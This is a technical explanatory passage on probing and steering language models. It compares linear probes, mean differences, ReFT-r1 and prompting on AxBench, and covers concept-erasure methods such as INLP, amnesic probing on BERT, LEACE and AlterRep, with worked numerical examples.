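The probe in AxBench is a logistic regression, like the one in CausalGym, but Wu and colleagues fitted it in a very different way.

| | CausalGym | AxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Training activations | 400, all from one slot in a short template | all tokens of 144 texts, each about 100 tokens long |
| Label | the sentence's grammatical feature | whether the whole text contains the concept |
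| Solver | SAGA | AdamW, a variant of Adam |
| Weights | L2 penalty, with a bias | length fixed at one, no bias |
| Criterion for choosing settings | effect of swaps on the output | detection of ten concepts |

AxBench gives every token the label of its text. The word "the" in an answer about happy mornings counts as an example of positive sentiment, so many of the probe's labels have little relation to the activations they are paired with.

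The last two rows of the table probably matter more. For birth years in Llama-2, the probe that predicted the year best was useless for intervening, and a suitable L2 penalty fixed this. Wu and colleagues tried several strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. But they also rescaled the weights to length one during training, which undoes the shrinking, so weight decay can hardly have changed the direction. The fixed length does limit how confident the probe can become, by an amount that depends on the size of the activations, but nobody tuned this limit for steering.

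### From token scores to a steering score

For detection, each token's score is the dot product of its activation with the probe direction. In one place the paper describes the score for the whole text as the highest token score, and in another as the average.

To steer Gemma, Wu and colleagues added αw to its activations while it answered ten new instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens each. They set α to the largest token score in the detection test, multiplied by one of 14 factors between 0.2 and 5. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor for each concept and the other five to compute the reported score.

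The paper prints several answers to a request to explain natural selection, all from the larger model steered toward positive sentiment. None of them was produced by steering with the probe's direction.

- With a prompt asking for positive sentiment, Gemma compared nature to an artist at work on a sculpture and went on to explain how birds' beaks evolve. The ratings were 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.
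- With a sparse autoencoder's direction, it described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The ratings were 1, 1 and 2, which gives 1.2.
- With ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering, it described colourful birds in a meadow and also scored 1.2. At a fifth of that strength, it explained variation by comparing species to children in a playground. This got 0 for the concept and therefore 0 overall.

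### The results

The table gives averages over the four layers. The full fine-tuning results cover only the smaller model and 20 concepts. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
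| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe, the mean difference and ReFT-r1 are statistically tied for first in detection. In steering, the probe ranks eleventh out of twelve methods (the table leaves out one weak method). If successful answers scored 1.2 and all others 0, the average steering scores would correspond to success in about one answer in twelve for the probe, one in five for the mean difference and almost one in two for ReFT-r1.

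The AUROCs also understate how hard it is to detect a rare concept. When 3,600 more negative texts were added, only about 1% of texts contained the concept, and the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.91 to between 0.68 and 0.73. The ranking of the methods changed little.

The two rows for sparse autoencoders show that better detection doesn't guarantee better steering. Choosing the direction that best detects the concept in the training texts, instead of the one whose description matches the concept, raises the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score.

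Part of the probe's deficit probably arises because the weights that best separate two classes also cancel noise, which makes them differ in direction from the mean difference. The choice of α may add to the deficit, since scaling the push by the token scores probably makes the push shorter for a probe, as in inference-time intervention. If the best push for the probe was more than five times its largest token score, the test did not include it.

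### Training one direction to detect and steer

Wu and colleagues train ReFT-r1's single vector w on the concept's positive texts. Each token's reading is h·w, with negative values replaced by zero. The method averages the k highest readings in the text, multiplies w by this average and adds the result to every token's activation. If the readings are 4, 3, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2, every token gets 3.5w. The training loss is the model's usual next-token loss on the positive text after this change, plus a penalty on the readings outside the top k, which add up to 0.5 in this example. A low loss therefore requires a direction that makes the concept's texts more probable when added and gives low readings for most tokens.

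Like DAS, ReFT-r1 is trained using the model's output, which the probe and the mean difference don't use. Using the output doesn't guarantee good steering, since the supervised steering vector in the last row of the table also uses it and steers worst of all. That vector is added to every token and trained to make the positive texts more probable. Training also sets its length, so multiplying it by a further factor may push the activations much too far. In the paper's sample, it produced gibberish even at the smallest factor.

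At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scores 0.633, close to the 0.698 for prompting. In the larger model, prompting scores about 1.07 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scores 0.630 and 0.401. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants Gemma to mention a concept.

### What a model's ratings can show

Unlike CausalGym's log odds-ratio, a rating of finished text reflects whether the text is still fluent and on topic, and it works for concepts with no single correct next word. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had to give the three ratings separately because, when it gave a single rating, it usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

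But the steering scores are coarse. If a push doubles the probability of cheerful words but none of them appears in the answer, the log odds-ratio changes while the steering score stays at zero. The score is also zero if the push turns the answer into gibberish. A low average could therefore mean either that the later layers barely respond to the probe direction or that pushing along it ruins the text.

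The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to ignore how informative an answer was, so a false account of natural selection could get the top rating. Some printed ratings also look wrong. For example, under strong steering with ReFT-r1, Gemma wrote about picnics and laughter and never mentioned natural selection. The paper presents this text as fluent but irrelevant, yet the ratings beneath it are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. These match the ratings for the playground answer, so this may be a copying error.

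GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive training texts and the steering prompts, and it may favour answers that resemble its own, which could raise the scores of prompting, fine-tuning and ReFT-r1. This is unlikely to explain why the probe does worse than the mean difference, because both used the same texts. The vague concept descriptions are a bigger problem for the sparse autoencoders. If a description is wrong, steering along the direction may have its real effect on the model and still score zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the poor results.

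A high steering score doesn't show that the model uses the direction in its normal processing. The score measures how well a method controls the model's output, and prompting, which uses no feature direction, scores highest.

### The predict/control discrepancy

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues found a similar gap with simpler concepts. They borrow the term "predict/control discrepancy" from Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), which means that the features researchers identify for predicting a model's behaviour differ from the ones that work for steering it.

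Bhalla and colleagues chose ten topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that leave room for them. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's name appeared in the 30 tokens the model wrote. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on its test data, but changing the output took much larger edits with a probe than with the best methods. The researchers suspect the probes had learned accidental correlations in the training sentences. Test sentences made in the same way would contain the same correlations, so perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out.

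The best methods were usually the logit lens and a trained variant, the tuned lens. A model uses a matrix to turn its last activation into a score for each possible token, and the logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier activation. To steer, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score for "coffee" and converted the scores back into an activation. The two lenses succeeded roughly 50% and 60% of the time at strengths that left the text about as coherent as normal. ReFT-r1, tested only on the smaller Gemma, was also competitive. Prompting combined success and coherence better than any of these methods.

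The measure favors the lenses because it counts appearances of the word whose score they raise. On three broader concepts (religious language, gendered language and French), no activation-based method did consistently well, and the logit lens could not be applied to French.

Differences between the directions may explain the discrepancy. The probes' directions were similar to the mean differences. The sparse autoencoders' directions were somewhat similar to both, but almost at right angles to the lenses'. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that probes, mean differences and sparse autoencoders mostly capture what has already appeared in the text, while the lenses capture what the model is about to write. For example, an activation can record that "coffee" appeared earlier without making the model any more likely to write it next.

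### Confining a probe to directions that affect the output

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to measure which directions the later layers respond to and to restrict a probe to those directions. They used 50 of the AxBench concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be 1 for tokens associated with the concept and 0 for all others. A small push v on the activation changes the tokens' scores before the softmax by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives. The total probability of the concept's tokens then changes by about

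Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where the covariance, the standard deviations σ and the correlation all weight each token by its probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third belongs to the concept. A push that raises the third token's score by 0.1 has a capacity of 0.04, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1, so the concept's probability rises by about 0.016. If the push raises the first token's score by 0.1 instead, the alignment is −0.5 and the concept's probability falls by about 0.01. If the concept's token starts with a probability of only 0.001, raising its score by 0.1 adds only about 0.0001, even though the alignment is still 1.

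Capacity doesn't depend on the concept. Its square is vᵀGv, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, so the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which a push of fixed length changes the output most. Shafran and Geva used them to fit what they call a causal probe:

1. They computed G at the tokens of the training texts, for the next prediction and up to seven later ones, and averaged the results.
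2. They kept the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
3. They trained a logistic probe by gradient descent and, after every update, projected its weights back onto the space that these eigenvectors span.

In the earlier example with shared noise, the best weights for reading truth were (1, −1). If the later layers responded only to the first entry, this procedure with a single eigenvector would reduce the weights to (1, 0), which is also the mean difference. The procedure gives the probe some information about the model's output, but less than DAS or ReFT-r1 gets, because it only restricts the probe to directions that change the output in some way. The labels alone determine which of these directions the probe uses.

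To test steering, Shafran and Geva had the models continue 16 neutral openings, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the continuations for concept and fluency. The table gives the median improvement over an ordinary probe. It also gives the effective number of directions, out of several thousand, over which each model's sensitivity is spread.

| Model | Effective number of directions | Median gain in steering (%) |
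|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 118 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 | 57 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 17 |

The gains are largest in the two models whose sensitivity is concentrated in the fewest directions. This would make sense if ordinary probes waste much of their weight on the other directions, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. The gains are relative to ordinary probes, so a score can still be low after a gain of 118%. Most of the improvement came from the concept appearing more in the text, and fluency changed little.

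Median detection accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, so 128 directions contain most of the information a probe needs to identify these concepts.

The confined probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier to compute. Shafran and Geva make no similar claim about ReFT-r1, which they call a strong baseline. Since the mean difference also detected concepts as well as the probe in AxBench, there is little practical reason yet to use a confined probe. It is mainly useful as evidence about why ordinary probes steer badly. In these experiments, Shafran and Geva chose push lengths from the same wide range for every method, so the way AxBench scales its pushes can't fully explain why ordinary probes steer badly.

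The evidence would be stronger if the comparison had included two more probes. The first, a probe confined to 128 random directions, would show how much of the benefit comes simply from having fewer weights to overfit with. The second, a probe with an L2 penalty chosen by its steering effect, might also recover part of the gain, as it did for birth years.

### Why a fixed direction falls short

Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase a concept's probability at each of many places in neutral text. For the same concept, these directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers, and in most of the models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. Any single vector added throughout a text is therefore a compromise that works better in some places than in others, whichever method produced it.

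Steering also mostly promotes words that were already fairly likely. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most probable before steering. Words about enjoyment are unlikely in the middle of an explanation of natural selection, so steering toward them raises their probability only a little. A prompt changes the context itself, which may be part of why prompting does so well in AxBench.

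Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if one picks the right features. AxBench had picked features by their descriptions or by how well they detected a concept. Shafran and Geva cite a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues, which found that directions optimised for detection often differ from those that influence the output.

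## Grammar in LSTMs and BERT: correcting, erasing and reversing what a probe reads

Steering along a fixed direction is the simplest way to use a probe's weights, but other methods came first. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers used probes to correct a language model's grammatical mistakes, erase grammatical information from its activations, and replace that information with its opposite. Erasing a direction tests whether the model depends on it, which adding a vector can't do.

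### Correcting an LSTM at the subject

An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a hidden activation and a separate memory cell from each word to the next. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural when at least three words separate it from the verb. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", their LSTM slightly preferred the incorrect "suggest" to "suggests".

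Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's state. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, several words before the verb. So they paused the LSTM just after the subject, moved its hidden activations and memory cells in the direction that reduced the probes' error, and then ran it on the rest of the sentence.

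For a logistic probe with weights w, let p be the probability it gives to "singular", and let y be 1 if the subject is singular and 0 if it is plural. The gradient of the probe's loss with respect to the activation is (p − y)w, so the correction is

h\* = h + η(y − p)w

where η is the step size, 0.5 in their experiment. This is steering along the probe's weights, with a strength that depends on how wrong the probe is. Take h = (3, 1), w = (0.8, 0.6) and no bias. The score is 3.0 and p is 0.95. If the subject is in fact plural, the correction adds −0.48w and lowers the score to 2.52. The probe still reads "singular" after this step, but less confidently.

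The correction raised the LSTM's accuracy on natural sentences from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on nonsense sentences with the same grammar from 70.7% to 75.6%. The first gain is only three sentences out of 41. The second is 18 out of 369, which is better evidence. In the example above, the correction multiplied the odds of "suggests" against "suggest" by about 2.2, enough to change which one the model rated more probable, and hardly affected the probabilities of the other words.

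The correction requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural, so it can't repair unlabelled sentences. It does show that the LSTM's later processing responds to changes along the probe's direction, although Giulianelli and colleagues don't report the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. They also found that probes trained at the subject worked poorly a few words later, so a direction that works at one word may not work at another.

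In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the same idea to a small transformer, Othello-GPT, which they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, and editing the activations along a probe's gradient, so that the probe read a disc as flipped, changed which moves the model predicted. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe is enough if its labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white". Adding the linear probe's direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves.

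### Erasing a direction

To erase an activation's component along a direction a of length one, subtract it:

h′ = h − (h·a)a

In the earlier swap example, where a is (0.8, 0.6), this changes the base activation (3, 1) to (0.6, −0.8). Every activation now has a component of zero along a, so a probe with this direction gives every sentence the same score.

Zero isn't necessarily neutral, though. In the same example, the singular sentence lay at 3.0 along a and the plural one at 0.4. If both were set to zero, a later layer that uses this direction would process both as plural. A common alternative is to move every activation to the average position along a, which would be 1.7 if these two sentences were typical. The formula is then h − ((h − μ)·a)a, where μ is the average activation.

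Even then, a new probe can often find the property along another direction. In the two-entry example from the discussion of truth, h₁ = s + n₁ + n₂ and h₂ = n₂, where s is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n₁ and n₂ are noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1). Erasing that direction turns both entries into (h₁ + h₂)/2, which is still 0.5 higher on average for true statements, so a second probe can use this difference.

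Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the procedure. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Erase its direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and erase its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. (With more than two classes, each round removes several directions.)

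Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, to remove the difference between words that lean male and words that lean female. They had labelled the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he", so a linear classifier could at first separate the two groups with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, a surprisingly slow removal for a property defined by one direction. A neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, which means that much of the information remained in non-linear form.

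In the two-entry example, the second round erases the direction (1, 1) and leaves nothing. INLP can thus destroy information unrelated to the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead proposes a single projection along the mean difference, which makes the two class averages equal. On the word vectors, this prevented linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on one measure of biased associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, so the later rounds may have been removing something else.

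### Amnesic probing on BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on. They erased a property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in BERT's input, so the model was right 94% of the time before erasure. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

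| Erased property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common class (%) | Directions removed | Words right after erasing (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
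| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can predict with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, but erasing this information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much erasing the property hurt BERT's predictions (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in absolute value, with a p-value of 0.87).

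Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. A bigger problem is that the more directions were removed to erase a property, the more damage the erasure did. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing as many as 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing that many at random is nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties for this reason. The results for single properties are more informative. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. A probe can read phrase boundaries at this layer, but BERT apparently doesn't use them there.

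In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Afterwards, BERT put "rotate" where "and" belonged and "final" in place of "a". In place of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage to the model probably wouldn't cause errors so specific to word class.

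### Erasing the wrong feature

INLP depends on the probe's direction, but a probe often uses other features besides the property it is meant to find. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the entry that encodes the property separates the classes perfectly by itself. Their proof is for maximum-margin classifiers, and an unpenalised logistic probe converges to one on separable data.

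Suppose an activation has one entry for a person's profession and one for gender. The training data for a gender probe contain these points:

- one gender: (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (1, 3)
- the other gender: (−1, −1), (1, −3) and (−1, −3)

A probe that uses only the gender entry separates the two groups, and the closest points are at distance 1 from the boundary. Giving both entries equal weight increases that distance to 1.41, so the maximum-margin direction is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between gender and profession.

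Erasing this direction moves (1, 3) to (−1, 1) and (1, −3) to (2, −2). Both people had a profession value of 1, but now one has −1 and the other 2, so the profession entry depends on gender. A classifier that used only the profession entry treated both genders alike, but the erasure makes it unfair. The erasure also causes it to make mistakes that would be counted as evidence in amnesic probing that it had been using gender.

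In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the useful features as their correlation with the unwanted property increased, until the main classifier performed at chance. This is a serious objection to treating every drop in accuracy as evidence that a model used the erased property. It applies less to Elazar and colleagues' phrase boundaries, because erasing them caused no drop. For part of speech, the random control doesn't settle the objection, because removing random directions doesn't specifically remove correlated features. Elazar and colleagues tried to address this by giving BERT back the correct labels and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech, but the retraining may have repaired some of the damage.

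### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces repeated probing with a formula. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it, LEACE prevents linear prediction of the property while changing the activations as little as possible, on average, among all methods that apply a fixed linear map and a constant shift. For two classes with mean difference δ, average activation μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the general formula reduces to

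h′ = h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction measures the property with the weights of the linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, which is a good direction for reading the property. LEACE uses this measurement to set how much to remove, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference δ.

In the example with shared noise, δ is (1, 0) and the discriminant's weights are (1, −1). The formula turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂ + 0.5, h₂). This removes the truth signal, but both entries still contain the shared noise n₂, which might represent the statement's topic. The average squared change is 1.25. Setting the first entry to its average would also make the class averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2.25 and that entry would lose n₂. Two rounds of INLP would remove all the information in both entries, including n₂.

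LEACE uses labels only to estimate δ, Σ and μ. If the label of every activation is also known during erasure, a smaller edit is possible. For two equally common classes, this edit subtracts δ/2 from each activation in one class and adds δ/2 to each in the other.

This removes leftover linear traces but doesn't separate correlated features. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, δ contains a difference in profession, and making gender linearly unpredictable requires removing that difference too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the activations' covariance with the label of the main task. Erasure also holds only for the data as a whole, so gender can be linearly unpredictable across all professions and still be predictable among nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out. And equal averages don't prevent a non-linear layer from using other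 differences between the classes, such as a larger spread in one of them.

### Making BERT misplace a clause boundary

In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater" because it is outside the relative clause "the officers love". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would make it agree with "officers" and choose "are". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tried to produce this mistake in BERT.

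Their method, AlterRep, first finds directions with INLP that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then sets the activation's sign along each direction. For a single direction a that is positive inside a clause, the two versions are

h⁺ = h − (h·a)a + α|h·a|a (inside)

h⁻ = h − (h·a)a − α|h·a|a (outside)

With h = (3, 1), a = (0.8, 0.6) and α = 1, h⁺ equals h and h⁻ is its mirror image, (−1.8, −2.6). Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4. In the example, α = 4 would move the activation's component along a from 3.0 to 12 or −12, probably well outside the range that real sentences produce. They report similar patterns for other values of α.

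They found the directions using past-tense sentences, where English verbs other than "be" have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to contain the verb's number directly. They then hid "is" or "are" in test sentences, changed BERT's activation at that position in one layer at a time, and measured the wrong form's share of the two forms' combined probability.

Without any change, this error probability was 8%. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Marking the verb as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, but the error was already low. In sentences that BERT had been getting wrong, marking the verb as outside lowered the error by up to 16 points. When the two nouns had the same number, or the sentence had no relative clause, neither change had a significant effect. Directions from one type of relative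 clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

General damage to the model explains these results less easily than it explains a drop in accuracy after erasure, because changes along the same directions can both cause and correct a specific mistake. Changes along eight random directions didn't produce the pattern, though this control matched the number of directions but not the size of the change. Probes could read the clause boundary accurately at every layer, but only changes in the middle layers, 5 to 8, had the predicted effect.

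### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared erasing and reversing directly. They train separate validation probes, which play no part in the intervention, to check the changed activations. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity is how well it left another property alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which involves control tasks, is a different measure.)

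For a property with two values, such as number, the definitions work like this:

- **Reversal to plural:** completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural". If this is 0.9, completeness is 0.9.
- **Erasure:** the probe should be completely unsure, so completeness is 1 minus twice its distance from 0.5. If it still gives "singular" 0.8, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.
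- **Selectivity:** this is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other property, as a fraction of the largest possible change. If the probability that a distracting noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78.

Their overall measure, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its low completeness gives it low reliability.

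Canby and colleagues intervened on the subject's number in BERT, using Wikipedia sentences, and checked whether the number of another noun before the verb stayed the same. They tested INLP, AlterRep, RLACE (the erasure method that had worked on GPT-J) and three methods that follow the gradient of a non-linear probe. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its best setting, and includes only the best of the three gradient methods.

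| Method | Operation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | reversing | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient of a non-linear probe | reversing | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erasing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erasing | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same probes here, so their results differ because of the operation each one applies. AlterRep's best setting was α = 0.1, so a small step past the boundary was enough. AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12, and the gradient methods did better in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers.

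They explain the low erasure scores by pointing out that every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural. "Boy" has a plural form but no form without number, so a validation probe was never trained on an activation from a noun without number. Their measure may also be too strict. Suppose an erasure moved every activation to the same point, and the validation probe classified that point as singular with certainty. No one could then recover the original number, yet completeness would be zero. A low score can therefore mean either that traces of number remain or that the erased activations all fall on one side of the probe's boundary.

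BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but after AlterRep it chose the wrong one almost every time. Even perfect erasure should only make BERT guess between the two forms, leaving about half of the verbs right. A larger drop in accuracy after reversal than after erasure is therefore partly a result of what reversal is meant to do.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, follow the gradient of the difference between the model's own scores for the two verbs, without using a probe. They report higher reliability than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70m. But at the last layer this gradient is the difference between the two verbs' output vectors. Pushing along it will favour one verb whether or not the model represents number, so the method is better suited to controlling a prediction than to explaining it.

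### Necessary and sufficient directions

Adding a vector tests whether a change along one direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour when the rest of the activation stays the same. Erasing the component along that direction tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour the model already shows. The two tests can give different results even for a direction the model uses.

Suppose a model stores the language of a text twice, in c₁ and c₂, which are both 1 for Chinese and 0 for English. Later layers make the model write Chinese if c₁ + c₂ is above 0.5. Adding 1 to c₁ in an English text makes the model write Chinese, so c₁ is sufficient. Setting c₁ to zero in a Chinese text leaves a sum of 1, and the model continues in Chinese, so c₁ isn't necessary. A threshold of 1.5 reverses both results. Setting c₁ to zero in a Chinese text then stops the model from writing Chinese, while adding 1 to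 c₁ in an English text does nothing, although adding 2 would work.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran both tests on real models, mainly the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. At each layer, Srivastav computed principal components from sentences in two languages and used the component that separated the languages best as the direction, instead of taking the direction from a probe.

With steering at layer 18 of 24, using a push five times the average distance between the languages, answers to English prompts were 99.4% Chinese characters. Random vectors of the same length produced only 2.7% Chinese characters. This control is stricter than the random directions in amnesic probing and AlterRep because it keeps the size of the push the same.

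Without erasure, 89.0% of the characters in answers to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Erasing the direction in any early or middle layer left this share unchanged. The share fell only when the direction was erased at the last layer, where it dropped to 17.6% and the model switched to English. Srivastav describes matched random controls only for steering, not for erasure, and steering at the last layer often made the text collapse into repetition. Some of the effect of erasing at that layer may therefore come from damage to the model, although damage alone wouldn't obviously make it switch to English.

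Srivastav's explanation is that the model stores the language redundantly, along several directions, so removing one isn't enough. This fits the results, but the two interventions also differ in size. Erasing moves a Chinese activation about half the distance between the two languages, to their average. The steering push at layer 18 was about ten times as long. A direction could pass the steering test and fail the erasure test simply because steering changed the activation much more.

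Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech in one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than normal. The drop was 17 to 46 points when the erasure was in the second half of the network. The later layers could presumably recompute the part of speech from the word's identity, which the erasure had not fully removed.

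A third possibility is that the erased direction was wrong. Suppose someone looks for the direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests, but the harmful requests in the training data are also more informal than the harmless ones. If refusal is (1, 0) and informality is (0, 3), the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is (1, 3). If two requests differ only in whether the model should refuse them, erasing (1, 3) leaves 90% of their difference in the first entry. Steering can still succeed, because a large enough push along (1, 3) also moves the first entry.

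An erasure without effect therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a property. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues also urge caution about their own negative results, because BERT's later layers are non-linear and may respond to a change in ways that linear directions don't capture. Redundancy can be tested, though. If erasing either of two directions alone has no effect, but erasing both changes the output, the model was using them as substitutes. Erasing the same property at every later layer would show whether the model had been rebuilding it. Both tests remove more from the activations than a single erasure does, so they need random controls that match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.
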